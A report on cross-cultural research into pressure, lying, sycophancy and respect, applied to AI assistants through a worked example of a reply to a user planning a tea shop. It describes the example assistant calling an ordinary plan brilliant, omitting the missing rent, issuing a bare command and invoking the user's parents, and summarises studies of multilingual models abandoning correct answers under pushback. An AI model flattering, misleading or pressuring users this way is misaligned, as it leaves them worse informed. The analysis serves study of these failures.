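A speaker's authority can make a request hard to refuse even when the wording shows no pressure. Goddard reports a script that the linguist Kyung Joo Yoon proposed for how younger Koreans deal with *noin*, respected old people. If a *noin* says "I want you to do something", the younger person feels unable to answer "I don't want to", and it would be very bad if the old person felt hurt. A grader that sees the sentence but doesn't know who said it would miss the pressure. An assistant doesn't have an elder's authority, but it can invoke that authority by writing "Your grandfather would want you to keep your job."

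Management researchers have compared such tactics across countries for decades. In 2000, Ping Ping Fu and Gary Yukl asked American and Chinese managers to rate the effectiveness of various ways of influencing colleagues. The Americans rated rational persuasion (facts and arguments) and exchanging favours higher than the Chinese did. The Chinese gave higher ratings to gifts, enlisting other people's support and appealing to someone higher up. Enlisting others resembles pressure to conform, and going over a colleague's head is an appeal to authority. In a later study of twelve regions, managers overall rated rational persuasion the most effective tactic.

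The shared preference for reasons is some evidence that a taste for argument isn't peculiar to the West. But effectiveness is different from acceptability, and what makes pressure effective can also make it less acceptable. An appeal to the boss, for example, may work because the colleague can't say no. If Chinese managers rate such appeals as more effective, that might mean that they are more acceptable in China, or that refusing has worse consequences there.

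David Ralston and colleagues came closer to the question of acceptability in a 2009 study that asked 9,990 managers and professionals in 41 societies about the ethics of different ways in which subordinates influence their superiors. Societies differed in their ratings, but the researchers found worldwide agreement on the ranking of the broad types of behaviour. An assistant that takes orders from its user is arguably more like a subordinate than a boss. But the respondents had careers in mind, and an employee who flatters or threatens a superior to get promoted is very different from an assistant that mentions someone's parents. Societies that agree on the ranking may also disagree about the point at which behaviour becomes unacceptable.

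### The repeated offer and the parents

In the tea-shop case, the wording of the user's refusal can hint at whether a second offer is welcome. "I wouldn't want to impose" is a typical ritual refusal, while "I've already made one" sounds final. But the wording is only a hint, because Gu's guests also gave reasons that their hosts were expected to disregard.

On its own, "I can still draw up that budget for you" puts very little pressure on the user in any of these communities. It isn't a question, so the user doesn't have to refuse a second time. Someone who wanted the budget can now accept without embarrassment, and someone who didn't can ignore the offer. A fifth or sixth repetition would be different, because an assistant doesn't have a host's claim on the other person's patience. Hosts and guests trade places over the years, so each gets a turn at insisting. An assistant and its user don't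 trade places, and the assistant has no reputation as a host that depends on the user accepting.

The rest of the reply changes how the offer sounds. By writing "Send me your monthly expenses", the assistant ignores the refusal, because a bare command in English conveys that the speaker expects the hearer to comply. The sentence about the parents then presses the user to give in because a grateful child would. A Syrian host who drags a guest indoors is at least giving the guest something, whereas the assistant is asking for details of the user's finances.

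The sentence about the parents would make refusing harder for most users who care what they owe their families, in whatever language they read it. It is less certain how many would object to it. An aunt who says the same thing knows what the parents gave up and will see them next week, whereas the assistant knows only what the user has typed. None of the studies described here measured whether people in different countries think a machine may remind them of their duty to their parents, so a developer can't assume that users will accept from an assistant what they would accept from an aunt. If the parents seem relevant to the decision, the assistant can ask whether the parents would have to help with the rent if the shop failed. The user can answer that question, and still decline the budget, without seeming ungrateful.

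## Deception: lies, misleading statements and polite agreement

The tea-shop reply also contains an untruth, because the assistant calls the user's plan brilliant when it is ordinary and leaves out the rent. A user can enjoy the praise without feeling pressured, which makes deception harder to notice than pressure. Some people would call the praise a lie, some a white lie, and others good manners. Researchers have compared such judgments in more than a dozen languages, but they disagree about whether people everywhere mean the same thing by "lie".

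### Three elements of a lie

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They treated lying as a matter of degree, so a statement with only two elements could still be a lie to some extent. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of elements, and asked English speakers in the United States whether the character had lied.

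In one story, Moe has eaten a cake and denies it, and his denial has all three elements. In another, a nurse who has mixed up two patients' charts gives a doctor a false answer, but believes it and doesn't mean to deceive anyone. In a third, Katerina tells her mother she is ill to avoid an arithmetic test, and then finds that she really is ill. In a fourth, a guest thanks his boss's wife for a "terrific party" after a dismal evening, without expecting her to believe it.

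American participants gave most weight to the speaker's belief, then to the intention to deceive, and least to whether the statement was false. *Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) recounts how other researchers repeated the experiment elsewhere. Saudi participants produced the same order. Participants in Ecuador and Spain also put belief first but put intention last. Participants in Japan and Indonesia put falsity first.

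*Lying* (Erut, 2021) describes a sharper contrast, which Eve Danziger reported in 2010. Mopan Maya participants said that a speaker who made an honest mistake had lied, while Americans did not. The Mopan participants also saw no lie when a speaker tried to deceive someone but happened to say something true. Erut's own research found that Shuar and Achuar communities in Ecuador judged false predictions to be lies even if the speaker had been sincere, while people in 13 other populations did not. If an assistant confidently predicted a good first year for the tea shop and the shop failed, a Shuar user might call the assistant a liar, while most others would say it had been mistaken.

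### Whether belief or fact matters more

Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, put versions of the eight stories to speakers of Indonesian (102 people), Mandarin Chinese (81), Hungarian (110) and Russian (119). Scores run from 1, certainly not a lie, to 7, certainly a lie. These are the averages for five of the stories:

| Story | Indonesian | Chinese | Hungarian | Russian |
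|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe denies eating the cake | 6.89 | 6.42 | 6.97 | 6.87 |
| The nurse makes an honest mistake | 4.59 | 5.44 | 2.47 | 3.48 |
| Katerina pretends to be ill but really is | 3.27 | 5.45 | 5.68 | 5.28 |
| The guest praises a dismal party | 5.25 | 4.42 | 5.37 | 4.96 |
| A golfer truthfully says who stepped on a friend's ball | 1.24 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.44 |

The full set of eight makes it possible to estimate how much each element adds to the score. For falsity, for example, one takes the average of the four stories with a false statement and subtracts the average of the four with a true one. In Indonesian this gives 5.4 − 2.3 = 3.1 points. The same calculation for every element and language gives:

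| Element | Indonesian | Chinese | Hungarian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| The speaker believes it is false | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| The speaker means to deceive | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The intention to deceive adds almost the same amount to the scores in all four languages. The groups differ over whether the facts or the speaker's beliefs matter more. Adha suggests that belief may play no part at all in the Indonesian and Chinese concepts, but the Chinese scores don't fit this well. Katerina's excuse scored 5.45 in Chinese even though it was true. Another woman hid a date from her boyfriend by saying something she knew to be true, and her statement scored only 3.26. Both women meant to deceive, so the obvious difference is that Katerina believed she was lying. But each combination of elements appears in only one story, so other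 details may have affected the scores.

Erut's larger comparison used adapted versions of the same stories with 1,307 people in ten countries, who spoke eleven languages. Erut set aside the answers in Shipibo, a language of Peru, partly because interviewers had translated the questions on the spot. In every other sample, people rated the story with all three elements as the clearest lie and the story with none as the least clear, and each element raised the ratings.

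The ranking of the elements was much less stable. In China, Korea, Peru and the United States, all three had roughly equal weight. Japan was the only country where belief counted for more than falsity, although the earlier Japanese study had put falsity first. Erut also did not reproduce the original American ranking, and points out that earlier researchers ranked the elements by average scores without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. A claim such as "the Japanese care about facts and Americans about beliefs" therefore has little support.

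The wording of the question also matters. Erut asked both whether the character "lied" and whether the character "told a lie". Falsity affected answers to the second question at least as much as intention did. In this sense, someone who innocently repeats a false rumour can tell a lie without lying. Japanese and Korean have no simple way to express the distinction, and an Indonesian dictionary defines *bohong*, the word used in Adha's study, as not matching the actual thing. Some apparent differences between concepts of lying may therefore come from what the words mean.

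### Deceiving people with the truth

Evidence for a shared concept of lying comes mostly from deceptive statements that are literally true. In *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?*, 3,660 people in ten countries (Chile, China, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States) considered literally true statements that implied something false. They judged whether the speaker had lied and whether what the speaker said was true. Some of the false implications led people to call a literally true statement false or to say that the speaker had lied, and the pattern of answers was very similar across countries.

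Reins and colleagues compared 300 people in the United Kingdom with 136 Russians in Moscow and 97 Russians living in Western countries. In one story, Emma buys a house with inherited money and later wins the lottery. An acquaintance asks how she could afford the house, and Emma wants to hide the inheritance. In one version, she says she won the lottery last year and bought the house. In another, she says only that a lottery win lets people buy the house of their dreams. In a third, she says nothing and shows a photograph of herself in front of the house with a giant lottery cheque.

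All three groups mostly considered it a lie when Emma's wording or the photograph created the false belief, and they were less sure about the vague remark. The Moscow group gave slightly lower ratings overall. Of the types of deception, only silent actions, such as showing the photograph, produced a statistically significant difference between the groups.

The kind of hint seems to matter more than the listener's country. Reins and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both Chinese and German participants mostly called it a lie to imply something false with a word like "some", as in "Some of the children failed" when all of them had. Both groups were more lenient about the study's hints that depended on the situation. In *Are false implicatures lies?*, Weissman and Terkourafi (2018) tested many types of false implicature, and participants strongly rated only a couple as lies.

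Meibauer (2016), in *Sind Lügenkonzepte kulturabhängig?* ("Are concepts of lying culture-dependent?"), argues that lying is the same act for all people, though societies use it differently. On this view, to lie is to break Grice's maxim against saying what one believes to be false. The rival view is that each culture has its own concept of lying.

The two bodies of evidence concern different situations, so they conflict less than these conclusions do. In the stories of the nurse and Katerina, a mistake or coincidence separates what is true from what the speaker believes. In the stories about implicature, the speaker knows the truth and means to deceive, and only the method varies. A Hungarian and an Indonesian can therefore agree about Emma and disagree about the nurse. Danziger's result is still hard for Meibauer to explain, because a sincere mistake doesn't break the maxim. Meibauer could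 reply that the Mopan word means something closer to "falsehood", but that would need evidence, such as whether Mopan speakers blame the person who made the mistake.

This disagreement matters for AI systems because they often make false statements without any sign of intent to deceive. An Indonesian user might call such an error *bohong*, while a Hungarian might not use the equivalent word, *hazugság*. A developer who counted complaints about "lying" in each language could then conclude that a model deceives Indonesians more, even though it made the same errors in both languages. It would be safer to record separately whether a statement is false, whether the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, and what the reader is likely to believe afterwards.

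### Lies that people excuse

People can call something a lie without condemning it. Adha's respondents in all four languages tended to see the guest's thanks as a lie, but they found such white lies acceptable and even recommended them as good manners. In Erut's study, the guest's thanks ranked as the second-clearest lie of the eight stories in seven of eleven samples, behind Moe's denial. Yet when Erut asked whether the character had done something bad, the intention to deceive mattered most, falsity mattered less, and the speaker's belief had no effect. The guest didn't mean to deceive anyone, so people could call the thanks a lie and see little harm in it.

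One exception is a 2010 study by Karol Hardin, cited by Weissman and Terkourafi, in which Spanish speakers in Ecuador considered something polite and not a lie, while English speakers considered it a lie. Erut later found that Ecuadorians and Americans put the eight stories in almost the same order, so the difference may be smaller than it seemed.

People who classify a deception the same way can still differ in how harshly they judge it. Both Russian groups in the study by Reins and colleagues found the deceptions less bad than the British did. In a 2013 comparison that Erut describes, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to call false statements lies, but less inclined to condemn them. A developer who inferred moral disapproval from the label "lie" would wrongly predict that the Chinese participants disapproved more than the Americans.

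Whether a deception is excused also depends on who is speaking to whom. Adha's Chinese respondents took a more negative view when a child deceived its parents. Among the Tzeltal of Mexico, according to research Erut cites, adults often lie to small children, both to influence their behaviour and to teach them not to be gullible. It isn't clear which of these roles an assistant has, if any. The guest's excuse doesn't fit an assistant well, because the host knows what guests say at the door and won't base an important decision on it, while someone planning a tea shop may well do so if an assistant calls the plan brilliant.

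Some false statements need no excuse. For example, an Iranian taxi driver who says that the ride is free deceives nobody who knows the custom, though a foreigner may believe the driver.

### What makes someone look like a liar

Many people in many countries also believe that liars avoid eye contact. *A World of Lies* (Global Deception Research Team, 2006) reported two surveys that together covered 75 countries and 43 languages. In one, 2,320 people in 58 countries answered the open question "How can you tell when people are lying?" About 64 percent said that liars avoid eye contact, far more than mentioned any other sign. In the other, 2,520 people in 63 countries completed a questionnaire, and about 72 percent said that liars make less eye contact than usual.

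The belief that liars avoid eye contact is a poor guide to whether someone is lying. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined more than a hundred samples and found practically no connection between eye contact and lying. Honest people look away because they are shy or thinking, or because lowering one's eyes is respectful where they grew up. Liars also know the stereotype and can look their listener in the eye.

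The example of averted gaze shows that people in many countries can recognise a marker that is not good evidence of deception. Readers may have similar stereotypes about writing, for instance that an evasive or long-winded answer is dishonest. A grader trained on their labels would mark down a careful answer with several qualifications and accept a confident falsehood. To find out whether a marker is evidence of deception, researchers have to test it on cases where they know what the speaker knew.

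### Courtesy and sycophancy

People complain about polite agreement more than any other form of untruth in AI systems. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) uses politeness theory to describe it as excessive protection of the user's face. A model protects positive face by endorsing a misguided choice, and negative face by withholding a correction that the user needs. Ordinary politeness does both to a lesser degree, so whether a response is sycophantic depends on what counts as excessive.

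The paper also contrasts models with human flatterers. A skilled flatterer wants something and creates openings for praise, while a model mostly responds to what the user says by agreeing with it. Users may not suspect a model of the ulterior motive that could lead them to discount a human flatterer's compliments.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates three behaviours that look alike. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked a neutral question. In genuine agreement, the model agrees with a claim that is correct. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user is right. An assistant can therefore flatter a user while correcting every factual error, and agreeing with everything a well-informed user says is not necessarily sycophantic.

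Whether praise misleads a user depends on how common the user thinks it is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 business plans are excellent and that an assistant calls all of these brilliant. If it also calls 45 of the 900 ordinary plans brilliant, 100 of the 145 plans it praises are excellent, or 69 percent. If it calls 810 of the ordinary plans brilliant, only 100 of 910 are excellent, or 11 percent, and the user learns almost nothing from the praise. A user who knows that the assistant praises nearly everyone isn't misled, but one who thinks it praises sparingly will be much too confident that their plan is excellent.

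Praise and agreement are courteous as long as readers can still work out the speaker's real assessment from the reply and their knowledge of local manners, and sycophantic when they can't. This standard can apply everywhere, even though the same word meets it in one community and fails it in another.

### Sycophancy across languages

Five studies from 2026 compare how models respond to users' opinions or mistaken beliefs in languages other than English. The largest, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on 33 topics in 38 languages. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one reply that endorsed the user's opinion and one that declined to. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the model assigned the endorsing reply a higher average probability per unit of text.

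They grouped the languages by how much training data exists. "Zero-shot" languages, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from the data that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. The rates for four of the models were:

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
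| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Mistral's rate rose by 29.2 percentage points from the high-resource to the zero-shot languages. The rise was almost the same for harmless topics (29.0 points) as for dangerous ones such as illegal activities (28.8). Sarvam-M's developers adapted it to Indian languages. Its rate did not rise in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, but rose by 36.4 points in the zero-shot group.

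These figures don't necessarily show that the models become more sycophantic. A model that understood nothing would favour the endorsing reply about half the time, unless something else about the replies influenced its choice. The zero-shot rates for all six models lie between 35 and 57 percent, so much of the rise could come from models guessing more often. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the rates above 70 percent that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that translated prompts miss forms of sycophancy specific to a region.

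Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated ignorance from yielding. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, and then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Most people disagree with that answer. Are you sure?" This gives four possible outcomes:

| First answer | The model keeps it | The model changes it |
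|---|---|---|
| Right | Robust | True sycophancy |
| Wrong | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

Llama 3.1 8B most often fell into the last category, in which a model doesn't know the answer and changes its response under pressure. A conventional test would record this as sycophancy. Across the three models, the new answer was correct in about 40 to 45 percent of such cases, so not all of these changes were harmful.

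Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, abandoned 64 percent of its correct answers in English but only 10 percent in Japanese on one of the two question sets, even though it was most accurate in English and least accurate in Japanese. Weak knowledge of a language therefore can't explain all of Qwen's sycophancy. On the same set, GPT-5.4 mini abandoned between 16 and 26 percent, depending on the language. Asking the models to reason before answering, either step by step or by way of English, reduced true sycophancy more reliably than telling them to resist pressure. Each set had only 100 questions per language.

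Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. They asked each question neutrally, and again with the user's belief stated. DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode was the least consistent. When the user stated a wrong belief, about 12 percent of its correct answers became wrong and about 18 percent became "uncertain".

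A model that retreats into uncertainty withholds a correction it could have given, even though it doesn't endorse the user's mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the way people hedge to protect someone's face, but they don't claim that the models intend it. Instructions against sycophancy sometimes made the problem worse by turning correct answers into uncertain ones. A test that counts only open agreement would miss these retreats and might even reward them.

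Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, studied opinions instead of facts. They translated 353 opinions about subjects such as abortion and climate change into five languages and asked three older models for their stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of the opinions in Arabic and 63 in English. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 in Arabic and 11 in English. But the prompt attributed each opinion to "one of my friends", so the user never expressed their own view for the model to agree with. The counts may differ simply because the models take different positions in different languages.

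### Local manners or weak training

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) provides the best evidence that models might be following local manners. The study tested seven models on false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student wanted study materials about it, or a professor wanted academic papers. An automated grader marked the phrases in each reply that corrected the user, directly or indirectly, and those that praised or confirmed the statement. The researchers checked the grader against native speakers' labels.

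When users asked for materials or papers, the models objected to the false statement in 65.3 percent of replies. Of all replies, 29.4 percent mixed objections with affirmation. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the replies that objected did so only indirectly. The researchers note that this fits the common description of these languages' speakers as communicating more indirectly than English and German speakers.

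Five of the seven models praised users most in Hindi, although earlier research describes compliments as common in American English and more restricted in South and East Asia. If the models had learned Indian manners, one would expect them to praise users less in Hindi, as well as being less direct. They may have learned only some customs, or their training may have made them vaguer and more flattering in Hindi.

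The other studies give even less reason to think that culture is responsible. Shah and colleagues' results follow the supply of training data, and the gap hardly changes with the topic, whereas manners usually depend on what people are talking about. Qwen yielded least in Japanese, contrary to the stereotype of Japanese deference. In Aldahlawi and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 123 opinions in Spanish and only 7 in Portuguese, a gap that is hard to explain by culture. Liu and colleagues tested only Chinese, so their results can't show whether the same models hedge less in English.

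To show that culture matters, researchers would need to compare models with people. They could ask native speakers of each language to correct the same false statements, then check whether the models' replies differ between languages in the same direction as the speakers' replies. They could also keep the language constant and vary the community, for instance by comparing users in Portugal with users in Brazil. If the model's politeness changed with the country but its knowledge did not, a shortage of training data would be a less likely explanation.

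An assistant that copies local manners faithfully could still fail the user. In an experiment with 300 people, *Pushback in a Haystack* found that ambiguous objections may leave a false belief uncorrected, because readers can take the reply as neutral or as agreement. Someone who grew up with indirect criticism may be better at spotting it in a friend's remarks than in a machine's. Researchers would have to test this in each language by asking readers what they believe after reading the reply.

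### The undeserved praise

If an assistant tells a user "Your plan for the shop is brilliant" and the plan is ordinary, the statement is false. It is harder to tell whether the assistant believes it is false. A developer can partly test this by giving the same model the plan in a new conversation, without saying whose it is, and asking for an assessment. If the model calls the plan reasonable but ordinary and points out that the rent is missing, the praise was not an honest mistake. That wouldn't prove that the assistant meant to deceive, but it would show that the user got a worse answer than the model could have given.

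The strength of "brilliant" as a compliment needs checking in each language. When native speakers labelled replies for *Pushback in a Haystack*, both German annotators rejected some labels that made sense in English, such as counting *praxisnah* ("practical") as praise. Likewise, the obvious dictionary equivalent of "brilliant" could be a stronger or weaker compliment than the English word. To check this, local users would have to say how good a plan they would expect after reading the translated sentence.

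The omission of the rent is easier to judge across languages. An assistant that praises a plan and mentions no serious problem implies that it knows of none. If it has noticed the gap, that implication is false, whatever the local customs about compliments. The ten-country results suggest that people in many places can hold such an implied falsehood against a speaker, even if they wouldn't all call it a lie. The assistant can be as warm as local manners require, as long as it also tells the user, in terms that user will understand, to find out the rent before resigning.

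## Disrespect: forms of address, rudeness and offence

Disrespect is a failure to give someone the standing they are owed, including a say over their own affairs and, in many communities, the courtesies that go with age or position. The tea-shop reply ends with "Send me your monthly expenses," which may slight the user because it is an order from something that is supposed to serve them, and because it asks for figures for a budget they have just declined.

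Disrespect is different from both unfriendliness and offensive content. A border guard who never smiles but says "sir" and explains each question is unfriendly but respectful. A young doctor who calls an eighty-year-old patient "sweetheart" is friendly, but the patient may well find it demeaning. Offensive content concerns what a text says about people, while disrespect concerns how the speaker treats the listener. An assistant can therefore explain an ethnic slur to a translator without disrespecting the translator, and it can be insolent without using offensive words.

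### Why people take offence

Brown and Levinson's theory explains how people avoid giving offence, but deals much less with people who give it. Culpeper (1996) therefore built a parallel but opposite framework in *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness*, and applied it to army training and plays, where rudeness is routine. The paper also covers mock impoliteness, such as insults that close friends trade for fun.

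Culpeper's later definition, in Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness*, describes impoliteness as a negative attitude towards certain behaviour in a certain context, so it doesn't depend on particular wordings. People take this attitude when the behaviour conflicts with what they expect, want or think right, and when it causes offence or they presume that it does. Offence is worse if the speaker seems to have intended it, but intention isn't required. A verb ending in a language model's reply can therefore offend a Korean user whether or not the model can intend anything.

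Disrespect, as defined here, is narrower than offence, because the offended person must also have been owed better treatment. A snob who expects waiters to bow may take offence at one who doesn't, but the waiter has done nothing disrespectful.

In *Cross-cultural variation in the perception of impoliteness*, Culpeper, Marti and colleagues compared what offends students in England, China, Finland, Germany and Turkey, using 100 reports from each country. They asked students about a conversation that had made them feel bad, and avoided the word "impolite" so as not to suggest an answer. They sorted the reports by what the other person had attacked or ignored. Two of the main categories were quality face, the wish for others to think well of one's abilities or looks, and equity rights, which include the right not to be "unfairly ordered about". Attacks on quality face were most common in the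 English reports, and breaches of equity rights in the Chinese ones.

The study is weak evidence that Chinese users will mind a plain command more than English users do, which would contradict the idea that English speakers are unusually protective of their autonomy. The reports depend on what had happened to the students as well as on what they mind, and equity rights also cover exploitation and other unfairness. The students were also young and mostly women. The study is better evidence that the grounds for offence are similar, since one short list of categories fitted most of the reports from all five countries. Culpeper, Schauer and colleagues (2014) analysed the emotions in the same reports and found that broad types of emotion varied less between countries than specific emotions did. Sadness, for example, was more common in the Chinese and Turkish reports.

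### Languages that require a level of respect

Modern English has one ordinary word for "you", but French has *tu* for friends and *vous* for strangers and superiors, and German has *du* and *Sie*. A translator of "Where are you?" must choose between *Où es-tu ?* and *Où êtes-vous ?*. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (2023) points out that a single sentence often gives too little information to decide.

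English is unusual in having no polite form of "you". *MASSIVE* (2022), a dataset of requests to virtual assistants in 51 languages, reports on forms of address in 40 of them. Of these, 21 have two levels of "you", eight have more, and seven let polite speakers leave the pronoun out. Only four have no such system. In some languages, the level of formality affects much of the vocabulary. "Me" is *kula* in formal Javanese and *aku* in casual Javanese, and according to *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in Indonesian languages, using the wrong level may come across as impolite or awkward.

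Korean speakers mark respect for the listener in the verb ending. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six styles, two of which are falling out of use. Three of the others are enough to show the problem with the assistant's command:

| Style | "Send me your monthly expenses" | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| *Hae* | *Wol jichul-eul bonae.* | Close friends, children |
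| *Haeyo* | *Wol jichul-eul bonaeseyo.* | Everyday politeness |
| *Hapsyo* | *Wol jichul-eul bonaesipsio.* | Formal service, official instructions |

In each sentence, *wol* means "monthly", *jichul* means "expenses", *-eul* marks the object, and *bonae* means "send". Korean speakers can leave out "me" and "your", but they have to choose a style. The translator can't tell from the English which one to use.

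The translator also has to decide whether to add the verb *ju-* ("give"), which turns the order into a request for a favour. *Bonae jwo* asks a favour in the *hae* style, which one might use with a friend, while *bonaesipsio* is an order in a very respectful form. A single politeness score can't represent this difference. Ide and Matsumoto denied that Japanese speakers choose such obligatory forms as a strategy to protect face, but the wrong form can still be an insult.

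Some languages also require speakers to show respect for people who aren't present. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with an honorific and *vah chikitsak hai* without. An assistant that mentions the user's mother in the second form could slight her while being polite to the user.

### How well models handle honorifics

*LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as assistants for Korean drivers and told them which of the three styles to use. The models were generally polite but often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. Automated graders made the same mistake. Their agreement with human labels for the styles was 0.69, and it rose to 0.94 when the researchers added a check of each sentence's ending.

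Mixing two polite styles may sound careless, but it is hardly disrespectful. Using *hae* with an adult stranger would be much worse. The test also leaves out the hardest part of the task, which is working out which style to use with a driver. The result is more worrying for grading, because a grader that can't reliably tell verb endings apart is a poor judge of disrespect in Korean. The remedy works only in languages where verb endings mark politeness.

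In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined the use of honorifics in 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles. The Bengali articles used honorifics for their subjects in 86.6 percent of cases, compared with 77.9 percent in Hindi. Writers in both languages tended to withhold them from the young, the infamous and foreigners. The study's ratios of honorific to plain forms imply that about 82 percent of men and 68 percent of women received honorifics in Hindi, compared with 88 and 85 percent in Bengali. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and its labels matched native speakers' labels more closely in Hindi than in Bengali.

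Mukherjee and colleagues also had six models write about or translate sentences about 1,000 subjects, and found that the models' use of honorifics differed from Wikipedia's. They treat this as a gap in cultural alignment, but matching Wikipedia wouldn't always be an improvement, because common usage is evidence of how much respect someone is owed but doesn't settle it. For example, Malala Yousafzai receives honorifics in the Bengali articles but not in the Hindi ones. A model that copied the Hindi pattern would match local usage but give many women less respect than comparable men.

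### Whether people agree on what is offensive

In two large studies, people in different countries judged the same English texts. Both studies concern offensive content, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether an assistant has treated its user with respect.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. On a chance-corrected measure like kappa, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in one region and people elsewhere. So two North Americans agreed only slightly more than a North American and someone from another region did.

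The low figures are partly due to the choice of comments. Half were selected in a way that favoured comments on which earlier raters had disagreed, and a further 40 percent mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. Participants from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned such groups. All the participants said they read English well, but for many it was a second language. Yet people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania were the most likely to say they didn't understand a comment, perhaps because people elsewhere were less willing to admit it.

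The companion analysis, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found that average ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and were highest in Arab countries and Latin America. Giving people a definition of "extremely offensive" reduced the regional differences but didn't remove them. Yet differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation, against 2.9 percent for country and 0.7 percent for region. Some of the individual variation must come from how strictly people use a rating scale, but some reflects their values. People who cared more than their compatriots about preventing harm, or about bodily and spiritual purity, gave higher ratings. A developer therefore can't predict much about what a user will find offensive from the user's country alone.

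Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, report much higher agreement. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled as hateful or not. The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2 percent of the posts, and those from at least four matched on 81.7 percent. Labels from Australia and Britain matched most often (83.7 percent) and those from Singapore and South Africa least (74.0 percent). Labels matched less often between countries further apart on an index of cultural distance, though there were only ten pairs to compare.

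These results conflict less with D3CODE than they appear to. Each country's verdict in CREHate was the majority vote of five people, which evens out individual differences, and the percentages include agreement by chance. Lee and colleagues also found that countries agreed with each other less, on average, than randomly mixed groups of raters did, which shows that nationality had some effect of its own.

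Disagreements in CREHate arose mostly from sarcasm and from raters' own views on divisive topics. Local knowledge could matter too. One British post contained a slur for Travellers, and Australia was the only country where most raters didn't consider the post hateful. Those raters may not have known the word, in which case their verdict isn't evidence of what Australians tolerate.

### How users' manners affect the replies

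Respect can also be a matter of whether a model serves everyone equally well. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, studied how users' politeness changes the replies they get, which is a different question from how users judge those replies. The researchers released PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, and gave the prompts to five models. The prompts range from "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain..." to "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement". Automatic tools scored each reply from 0 to 1 on qualities such as coherence and readability. Averaging the published scores over the five models gives:

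| How the user asks | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Apologetic | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Bare command | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Scornful ("Seriously? You don't already know...") | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Condescending | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The paper concludes that courtesy or directness works best in English, deference in Hindi and assertiveness in Spanish. The English averages support directness more than courtesy, although a polite earlier conversation raised the English average from about 0.60 to 0.63.

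Mehta and colleagues suggest that the models have absorbed Spanish speakers' acceptance of assertive talk. But the prompts in that category are scornful, and the study doesn't show that Spanish speakers welcome scorn. The scoring is also doubtful outside English. For example, the readability formula uses syllable counts and constants fitted to English, so the lower totals in Hindi and Spanish may have little to do with the replies. Newer models have since replaced all five in the study. If the effect exists in current models, people who keep to the manners they grew up with could get worse answers than people who don't, which would be unfair even if every answer were courteous.

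### AI drafts and the sender's manners

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss in their own language. The employees wrote the first email without help. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, one blunt and one deferential. The researchers counted apologies, hedges and similar markers per 100 words.

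Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of these markers. The blunt draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.7, while the deferential draft changed it by only 0.2. The deferential draft raised the American count by 4.9, and the blunt one changed it by 0.5. Participants made few changes to the drafts, and on average more than 85 percent of the words in the final emails came from the AI.

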